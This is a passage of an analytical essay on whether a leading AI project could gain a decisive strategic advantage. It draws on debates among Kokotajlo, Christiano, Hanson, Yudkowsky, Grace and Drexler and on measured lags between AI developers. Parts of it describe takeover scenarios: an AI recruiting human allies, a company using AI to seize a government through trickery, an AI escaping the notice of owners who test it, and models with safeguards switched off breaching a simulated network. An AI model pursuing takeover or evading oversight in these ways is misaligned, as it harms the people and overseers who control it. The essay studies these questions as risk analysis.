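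The examples also concern great powers, which already make up a large part of the world. A reader observed that a project spending a billion dollars a year accounts for about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy. It would have to double about 17 times to equal the world economy. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had an even smaller share of Mexico's income when he landed there, and ruled the country three years later.

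Participants in Katja Grace's group disagreed about why the Spanish conquered the Aztecs. Some credited the superior technology of a few hundred Spaniards, while others stressed disease, the capture of enemy leaders and the many local rebels who joined the invaders. Kokotajlo thought that an AI might find human allies in the same way. The comparison fits an AI facing people who have nothing like it much better than it fits a race between AI projects, where a rival may be only a few months behind.

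### Hoarding and trading

In Kokotajlo's model, a project can get far ahead of every rival and stay there even if the rest of the world together makes more discoveries. Each project can use its own secret discoveries and everything that others publish, so the project with the most secrets has the most to work with. He argued that a single company could keep secrets better than a whole economy. England had tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise.

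In his scenario, the leader begins a year ahead, but spying, sales and leaks cut the lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he had assumed, they equal only 5 to 50 years, and they reach his threshold of 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as it was during the Industrial Revolution.

Christiano's main criticism, in the comments on the essay, was that a project that hoards its discoveries cannot afford to stay ahead. Companies charge others to use their inventions and spend the money on equipment and on developing more inventions. They also pay to use each other's private technology. A project that refused to sell would have less money, equipment and technology than its competitors. He also doubted that AI progress came mostly from a few brilliant people talking to each other. He gave more weight to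 computing, energy and data, which a project has to buy.

Kokotajlo answered that investors or a parent company could support a project for years without sales. Such support is harder to sustain when the economy is booming, because a backer rich enough to fund the leader one year may be too small three years later. Another reader suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. This weakens Christiano's objection, though customers can still learn from what they buy. Kokotajlo also suggested that a government could tax the growing economy and give the money to one secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. By the end, they disagreed mostly about companies.

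### What Kokotajlo revised

In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the central argument. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead measured in discoveries with one measured in time, and that none of his critics had noticed.

Suppose every project uses 100 new discoveries a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If general progress becomes ten times as fast, rivals gain 1,000 discoveries a year, and the same 300 put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000. The original essay's standard requires this larger advantage, because three years at the new speed had to equal thirty at the old.

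Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Likewise, in the growth models, a constant lead time becomes a widening capability gap. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the cars also have a strong wind behind them, which pushes both equally and supplies nine-tenths of the acceleration. The distance between them then hardly grows, and the time between them shrinks to a fraction of three seconds.

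The correction makes the outcome depend on how much of the progress happens inside the leading project. Kokotajlo still believed that a 30-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era and that faster progress shortens the lead required. He also thought that a company with 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. With its AI's help, such a company might take control of the US government through lobbying, activism and trickery, without having to fight it. But where research is spread across many projects, he now saw a strong force working against any one of them.

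### Three rare properties

The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical, based on the history of technology. He argues that few technologies arrive in very large jumps, few improve all kinds of abilities, and few powerful ones stay secret within one project for long. A technology with all three properties would be rarer still. Katja Grace quotes Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher, as saying that he never saw a system's overall design make a huge difference compared with other reasonable designs. Getting many details right mattered more, and that kind of progress rarely comes all at once.

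The atomic bomb had the first property and, for a few years, part of the third. It made the United States better only at destruction. Electricity had the second property, but it spread gradually and in public.

The rarity of the combination depends on whether the three properties tend to occur together. Suppose one technology in twenty has each property. If the properties are independent, one in 8,000 has all three. But as a reader of Hanson's argument pointed out, an AI that improves itself would probably improve many abilities, and do so quickly. If half of all broadly useful technologies arrived in jumps, the figure would be one in 800. Multiplying probabilities is unreliable elsewhere in the argument for the same reason, because the steps depend on each other.

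If progress is fast enough, the secrecy also need not last long, and Ord's estimate of how soon key ideas leak is compatible with this. Hanson's probability of much less than 1 per cent is for a longer chain of events, in which an AI also becomes an independent agent, changes its goals radically and escapes the notice of owners who test it heavily. It is therefore of little use for judging the case of a government that uses an obedient AI against its rivals.

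### Which technologies to compare

Bostrom's table contains weapons and space projects, but a list of other technologies leads to a different answer. The blog essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses the example of electricity. Thomas Edison became rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country has electricity today. The choice of comparison settles much of the dispute before any evidence is considered. The essay assumes that AI is no more important than electricity, cars or computers, which someone who expects an intelligence explosion rejects. Someone who chooses the atomic bomb assumes that AI will be a powerful weapon under state control.

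Neither list includes a technology that does the research needed to improve itself. Atomic bombs were not tools for designing better bombs, so the American lead did not tend to grow on its own. Industrial machines did help make better machines, but this happened over decades and across thousands of firms that bought from one another. In his 2014 contribution to Katja Grace's notes, Christiano observed that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a coalition. He concluded that anyone who expects AI to give a small group a decisive advantage has to explain why AI is unusual. The main explanation offered is the feedback loop in which AI does research that improves AI. Estimates of the loop's strength come from recent software because no older technology has a similar one.

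## How large the gaps between AI developers are now

Researchers can't learn from older technologies how long a lead in AI lasts, but they can measure current leads by giving every developer's models the same tests. Most published measurements compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese, so the comparison has also become a rough measure of the gap between the two countries.

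*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) gives the latest figures, for 3 December. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high on the Progress Index, compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, which an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

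These lags depend partly on release dates. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November, and the lag grew by 29 days over the next month because no better open-weight model appeared. When released, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

### Other tests, other lags

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its estimates of the lag. For cybersecurity, its researchers Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a separate index. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, worked from METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete,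 according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. (Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.)

| Date | Measured by | Test | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | 4 months |
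| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index | 3 months |

The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity than in general ability. In May, Dario Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Yet the cybersecurity index still showed a lag of six to seven months in October. AISI's estimates also vary by task, from about four or five months on narrow tasks to about seven on long simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier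 cyber performance*.

It is hard to say whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's figure fell from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025, while Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and has since fallen to between two and three and a half months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, instead finds the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The two use different tests, but a single strong release can evidently change the measured lag within weeks.

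In the same analysis, open models are four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can prepare models for public questions, so the private figure is probably more accurate. If so, most of the lags in the table are underestimates.

All these figures also measure how long ago the leader passed the follower's present level, whereas lead time is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that lead time is a forecast and therefore more uncertain. The two can differ. Mozilla estimates that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would reach the level of today's closed models in about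 three months, which is shorter than the measured lag of 4.4 months. If research sped up only for the leaders, lead time would be longer than the measured lag.

### The gaps between the leaders

The leading American developers are much closer to one another. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting ranks first on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which is separate from its Progress Index. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that at the next setting down it scores 62, level with its closest competitors. The ranking thus depends on how much computing a customer is willing to pay for.

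Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on this index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Three months earlier, in September, Kimi K3 had 60 points and Claude Opus 5 had 63, according to Mint's *India's IT services industry could get a slice of the AI revenue*. The two gaps are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in between.

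Users' votes rank the models differently. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. In the last week of November, Google had the top three models, with Meta's Muse Wonder tied for third, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a ranking from a Chinese technology site. Google's best model had 1,527 points, Fable 5.2 had 1,502 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1,483. Under the standard rating formula, users would prefer Google's model to Fable 5.2 about 54 per cent of the time and to Kimi about 56 per cent. In a separate ranking for building web pages, Fable 5.2 was first, and users would prefer it to Kimi about 69 per cent of the time. Votes on easy requests may not reveal large differences in ability, because two good answers to a simple question look much alike.

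The first step of Bostrom's argument requires one project to be ahead when AI can drive its own improvement. On this evidence, it is hard even to tell which American company is ahead now.

### Why followers stay close

Followers stay this close despite having far fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If software efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer with a tenth of the compute would be about 15 months behind. This conversion is rough, because a company's compute budget also pays for experiments and for serving customers. But most of the measured lags are less than half that long, so followers must be making up much of the difference in some other way.

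Developers that are behind can copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some using several times less computing power for training. But copying takes time even when the method is obvious, since a new training run might last three months. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copied methods could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

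Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, but the richest companies attract people too. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Hiring may therefore help the leaders as much as it helps their competitors.

Distillation (training on another model's answers) favours followers more clearly, because a leader has no better model to learn from. It also requires little data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its use of Claude. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective. At the rate of progress estimated by Ho and colleagues, a threefold gain would save a follower about seven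 months. Tarun Chhabra thinks the American lead would be 18 months without distillation, instead of six to nine, which implies a four- to sixfold gain. Chhabra works for a company with an interest in stopping distillation, but his figure is compatible with Epoch AI's.

Distilled models have weaknesses that benchmarks may miss. They often do worse on tasks that require wide knowledge, and a much smaller model cannot learn to do everything its teacher can. Developers that use distillation still need their own systems for reinforcement learning.

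Stealing a model's parameters would shorten a lead more than any of this, but it might never affect the measured lags, because a government that had stolen a model would have little reason to release the model publicly.

Having a model's parameters is also of limited use without the chips to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the configuration in Mozilla's report uses at least 64 specialised processors. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points behind. A small state or company that downloads a leading model may lack the chips to run it and have to use a weaker one.

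### What could lengthen the lag

American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, while export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips. Epoch AI therefore thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much before 2028 or 2029. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that it may be widening. Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and China may eventually learn to make enough of its own.

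Distillation may become harder. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies were illicitly distilling American models, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on the use of Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive without stopping state-backed efforts. A leader could prevent distillation by using its best model only internally, but it would give up the revenue from selling that model.

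Leaders also have advantages that are hard for rivals to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training them continually on user feedback. A developer that publishes its model's parameters doesn't see most of the conversations people have with it. The companies with the most chips can also run more copies of their best AI on their own research. Epoch AI judged in April that this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years.

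### Algorithms and the value of a secret

How far a leader can protect its lead depends on what the lead consists of. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of training compute have usually been too high.

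In Kaplan's comparison of older OpenAI models, reinforcement learning improved o1 more than better pretraining improved GPT-4.5. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. But GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better pretraining loss than either but scored only 137.

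If a lead comes mostly from methods, a rival can close much of it by learning them, without first building a chip industry. OpenAI's 15.5-point gain was almost twice the average 8-point gap between open and closed models in May 2026, assuming the two versions of the index are comparable. Yet DeepSeek-R1, which uses the same general approach as o1, was only 130 days behind when it came out.

This is compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, because Kaplan is describing growth over time and Epoch AI is describing differences between companies. If every company soon adopts the same algorithms, the algorithms can account for most of the progress while chips account for most of the remaining gap. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out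 which ideas work. A company with more chips will tend to discover the next method first, but to stay ahead it must discover another before its rivals copy that one.

A method is also easier to copy when its central idea fits into a sentence, as the idea behind reasoning models did. A rival would need much longer to rebuild a collection of thousands of training tasks, each with a reliable way to check the result. A lead that depends on many pieces of work like this could last longer than o1's did.

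### When a few months decide the result

Even a lead that rivals close within months may give a developer a large advantage while it lasts. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published the results of Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took it five months to build. The network had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to take control of the network's research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

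Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching it or responding to the attack. One of the usual Windows defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A setup error also started the models with more access than the institute had intended. Most real companies have larger networks that rely on cloud services, so the success rate could be quite different there. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same test, so easy conditions alone cannot explain the other models' success.

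GPT-5.6 was available by mid-July, and GPT-6 Astra came out in about September. A developer a few months behind OpenAI might therefore have had a model that always failed this test when OpenAI had one that always passed. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about two months later and also passed every time, with a median time of 15 hours and a median cost of $168 per run, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A lead of two or three months can thus mean that only the leader's model can do a task, or just that it does the task faster and more cheaply. A study by Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found that open models were 5.7 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. The length of tasks that AI could complete was doubling every 5.7 months, so the leading models could handle tasks about twice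 as long.

A perfect score in 12 runs is far from proof of the reliability needed to disarm a rival. A model with a 78 per cent success rate would pass 12 runs in a row about one time in twenty. Even a model with a 95 per cent success rate would have only a 36 per cent chance of breaking into all of 20 separate networks, if each attempt were independent. The rival would also be defending its networks, probably with its own AI.

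The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It now thinks open-weight models with comparable abilities may appear in 2027, as Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports.

Anthropic has already had a lead of this kind. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. It gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Zhipu AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. By then Anthropic had used its lead to repair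 other people's software, which leaves later attackers, including a future leading AI developer, with fewer weaknesses to exploit.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

The published lags compare models that outsiders can use, but developers finish their models before they release them. If a leader keeps each model in-house for four months and a follower for one, a public lag of three months means a real lag of six. If the follower waits longer than the leader, the real lag is shorter than the public one. Researchers would need to know both delays to correct the figures, and companies rarely disclose these delays.

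The leaders certainly have stronger models than the ones they sell. In a statement about cyber capabilities, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the company's "Critical" risk level, so it had evidence of Astra's abilities before customers had access. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company has since published a graph of its models' pretraining loss, which shows a further improvement from GPT-6.2 to its next internal model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the graph gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Rivals may therefore misjudge their own lag as badly as outside researchers do.

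Keeping models internal can also hide an acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz discusses METR's investigation of Anthropic. The estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times when recent internal models are included. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. An intelligence explosion would make such gaps harder to see, because a few months of secrecy would hide far more progress. Some researchers also expect developers to rely more on internal deployment as their AI improves.

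Trailing developers also hold models back. @IT reports that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its parameters has grown, and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews towards commercial decisions. Some Chinese models are closed. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, one of these, was released on 16 November and scored 1,752 points in Arena's ranking for building web pages, nine fewer than GPT-6.2 Astra and 69 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Comparing only open-weight models therefore makes China look further behind on that test than it is. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but without similar access to Moonshot and Alibaba, researchers cannot tell whether the lag between the strongest American and Chinese models is longer or shorter than the one they have measured.

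## The argument that shared tools let humans and rivals keep pace

The measured lags are gaps between one developer's models and another's. Several writers have argued more generally that nobody needs to fall far behind while everyone can use the same AI. Most of them were writing about competition between machines and people, so their argument can hold for rival projects and fail for human workers, or the other way round.

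### People with tools as the standard

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls human-level ability a moving target, because the people an advanced AI would have to surpass will have AI tools of their own. In her example, an AI that made pictures by itself in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 with an image generator. If people get a tool version of every new ability, an autonomous AI may never be overwhelmingly better than they are at important tasks. Grace argues that a smaller gap would slow any loss of human control and make it easier to prevent, for example by subsidising human involvement, though she does not claim that people would win.

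She lists three advantages that an autonomous AI might keep over a person with a tool:

- *No equivalent tool.* Developers might be unable to train some abilities into a system without also producing one that pursues goals.
- *Knowledge of the final goal.* An autonomous AI can fit every small choice to the purpose of the whole job, while a tool that does one part of the job cannot.
- *Smoother use.* Someone who is good at mental arithmetic uses it more often than someone who has to get out a calculator.

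Grace thinks smoothness matters mostly for quick, unimportant tasks. Mental arithmetic may help a shopper buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to find a calculator. She therefore imagines autonomous AI doing best in fast-changing strategic situations, while people with tools do most of the large, one-off work such as advanced science.

AI companies have since moved towards agents even for research, though OpenAI's agents do very little of the high-level planning. An agent can therefore serve as a tool for whoever directs it. The difference between tools and agents matters less in a race between projects than Grace's list suggests, because a rival can use agents too.

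A reader of Grace's essay objected that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs will be better than a person with an AI. The objection holds once the person adds nothing that a second AI couldn't. Human workers would then be worse off, but a rival project can also use two AIs together.

### Knowledge as a shared stock

Grace also doubts that an AI could overpower humanity just by being cleverer than any individual. People are powerful largely because they share and accumulate discoveries. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob depends on other people's inventions and on the banks and communications that let enormous numbers of people work together.

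By this reasoning, an AI twice as clever as any person could buy a larger share of the technology everyone else uses, but its technology would not be twice as good. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the exceptional mathematician John von Neumann among them. She expects a moderately superhuman AI to sell its work and add to the common stock of knowledge, as households sell their labour, instead of building a private economy. Its owners would collect the money, and everyone would benefit from its inventions.

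Grace concedes that a large group of AIs could do what one could not, and that AIs would probably absorb information and coordinate better than people. Those concessions matter more now than in 2022. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million automated researchers at one company is 200 times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. Such a company would be more like a scientific community than like Alice. It could read everything other researchers published while keeping its own results secret. Grace's argument is therefore much stronger against a single brilliant machine than against a company running millions of copies.

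### Whether AI can outdo people who use it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's environment, which people have always increased through technology. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but technology lets them alter the planet's climate.

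Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for tasks that need superhuman speed, such as chess, where a human player with a strong program can hardly do better than accept its moves. But they think few real tasks need such speed. When one does, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and leave people in control of the whole. In many other fields, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading people to act against their own interests or at forecasting events such as elections. Later experiments have tested the prediction about forecasting.

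If there is little room for improvement, a large lead in AI brings little advantage. Grace makes a similar point about noughts and crosses, in which no machine can beat a person who plays perfectly. But she notes that in direct contests, the value of a performance depends on the opponent's. Trials may turn out much as they do today if both sides have equally superb AI lawyers, but not if only the prosecution has one. A contest between AI projects is more like a trial than a game of noughts and crosses.

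Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and they reject the possibility of a very rapid takeoff. They therefore say little about a leader that tries to disarm its rivals, the case where speed might matter most. A country under cyberattack could automate its defence, just as engineers automate the fast part of reactor control. But its system would have to be about as good as the attacker's, so even where speed matters, rivals would still need access to the best tools.

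### Inventing alone or together

In a series of blog posts in late 2008, Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a project could pull ahead by inventing on its own. The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI's sudden burst of self-improvement.) Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

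Hanson thought that the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped much, because useful tools require thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's inventions had not sped up his team's inventing enough, and that an AI that could rewrite itself might not have that problem.

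Yudkowsky also thought that such an AI's improvements would stay with it. Two AIs with different designs would store what they had learned in incompatible ways, and even two copies of one program might form different internal concepts of the same apple. An AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI built differently. He pointed out that programmers in 2008 shared data and a few general algorithms, but almost never what a program had learned.

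Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many incompatible forms and then converge on common standards, and that established groups that share improvements rarely lose to loners who start from scratch. He came to think the disagreement was about whether AI improves mainly through architecture (the basic design of a system) or through content (the many small parts that developers can exchange). If content matters most and developers share it, the whole industry can grow very quickly without one project getting far ahead. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a millionfold, which Hanson considered nowhere near enough for an unnoticed AI to take over the world.

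Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Distillation now transfers abilities between models through ordinary text, even when their internal designs differ, so the barrier Yudkowsky described has turned out to be low. But the reasoning method behind OpenAI's o1 suggests that a single insight can matter more than Hanson expected, even though rivals soon copied it. An important insight can therefore give one project a temporary lead.

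Hanson repeated his view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He said that most innovation consists of many small advances, and that even AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was no larger a jump than earlier ones in computing. He also thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too long given how much AI research AI systems already do. He based that forecast partly on his belief in small steps, so this counts somewhat against that belief, but not against his claim that information leaks between competitors.

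Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their debate suggests. Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The lead tends to be larger when each win makes the next one easier or when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when information leaks or when competitors share standards or need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added the speed at which a project's output improves the project itself. Hanson also suggested that rival projects could buy shares in one another, so that none would lose everything if another won.

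In reply to Hanson's closing post, Yudkowsky said it was much easier to argue that AIs would keep pace with each other than that humans would keep pace with AIs as a group. Nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain, and its neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second. He compared humans to a country that cannot adopt any new technology. Even if he is right, AIs could outpace humans without any single project gaining a decisive advantage.

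### AI as a set of services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the most detailed picture of a world in which this might happen. It describes advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and programming, and one of those services is developing new ones. In this world, developers in many organisations automate research task by task, without any single machine having to improve itself. The world's AI as a whole remains far more capable than any one system.

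In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described "superpowers" in skills such as hacking, strategy and technology development. Drexler points out that, by Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so only one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler uses "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by today's standards but that rivals may also have. Progress in AI can make supercapabilities common without giving anyone a superpower.

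He also explains how people could stay in charge without slowing research down. People who take part in every step may delay the work, but they can set goals or watch for danger from outside the main loop. Strategy usually doesn't require split-second decisions, as missile guidance and financial trading do, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also give a person excellent options to choose from. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise advise against having a person approve every decision, because the reviewer would end up approving decisions without really checking them, or the company would lose to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic stops.

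Drexler's reassuring picture assumes that the services remain widely available, but a leader could restrict access. He writes that if rapidly improving proprietary tools drive research, wide gaps could open between competing groups and give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

### How much the human step costs

Even with the best tools, people will fall behind an autonomous AI if too much of the work has to wait for them. Suppose a task takes a person 100 hours, including 10 hours of judgement that the person must still do when using a tool. The tool does the other 90 hours of work 100 times faster, in 54 minutes, so the person finishes in 10.9 hours, about 9 times faster. An autonomous AI that does everything 100 times faster, including the judgement, finishes in one hour.

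If *h* is the share of the work that needs a person and the tool is *k* times as fast as a person, the overall speed-up is:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

| Share of the work that needs a person | Speed-up with a tool 100 times as fast | Speed-up with a tool 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 50 times | 91 times |
| 0.1% | 91 times | 500 times |
| None (autonomous AI) | 100 times | 1,000 times |

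If a tenth of the work always needs a person, even an infinitely fast tool cannot make the work more than ten times faster. People can keep pace with improving AI only if their share of the work keeps shrinking. One way to shrink it is for people to guide the work rather than take part in it, a distinction Drexler makes.

Some delays affect people and machines alike. Suppose another tenth of the task is a physical experiment that nobody can speed up. The autonomous AI is then only about 9 times as fast as an unaided person, and the person with the tool is about 5 times as fast. The AI's advantage over the person with the tool falls from elevenfold to less than twofold. The formula also does not account for quality. Human judgement may save more time by catching mistakes than it takes, and Grace expects employers to prefer people with tools for some jobs because employers cannot be sure what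 an autonomous AI is trying to do.

A leading project has a smaller advantage over a follower when both still rely on people for some of the work. Suppose the leader's tool works 100 times as fast as a person and the follower's 50 times. If both projects leave a tenth of the work to people, the leader is only 8 per cent faster overall. If both automate everything, the leader is twice as fast. If only the leader automates everything, it is about 12 times as fast. A follower that keeps people in its research out of caution could therefore lose more speed than it would by having a worse tool, which gives it a strong incentive to remove them as well.

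### If the leader withholds its tools

These comparisons assume that rivals can get good tools when they need them. But the leader can refuse to share its tools, as UberTool does, and AI companies already have stronger models than the ones they sell. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that the industry was moving away from sharing knowledge openly. They say this might slow progress in general, but it could also help one company stay ahead.

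Grace's economic argument addresses only part of this objection. A company can sell what its AI produces without selling access to the AI. Its customers would get better medicines or software, but not the means to invent the next ones. A leader has most reason to withhold AI that does AI research, which is also what its rivals most need.

A serious rival that can't use the leader's tools still has its own, along with open-weight models and published research. If it is three months behind, its AI is about as good as the leader's was three months ago. As in the growth models, that is a small handicap at today's pace but an enormous one if progress has become ten times as fast. Rivals can therefore keep pace without the leader's latest tools only while AI improves slowly enough that tools a few months old are nearly as good as new ones.

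A rival that only wants to avoid defeat may not need tools as good as the leader's. Drexler suggests using advanced AI to prepare defences before any threat appears. Teams of AIs would compete to attack and defend simulated systems, and the defenders would get far more resources than a real attacker could have. A rival with weaker AI could do some of this if it started early enough and had plenty of chips. It would still have to anticipate methods of attack that only the leader's AI could invent.

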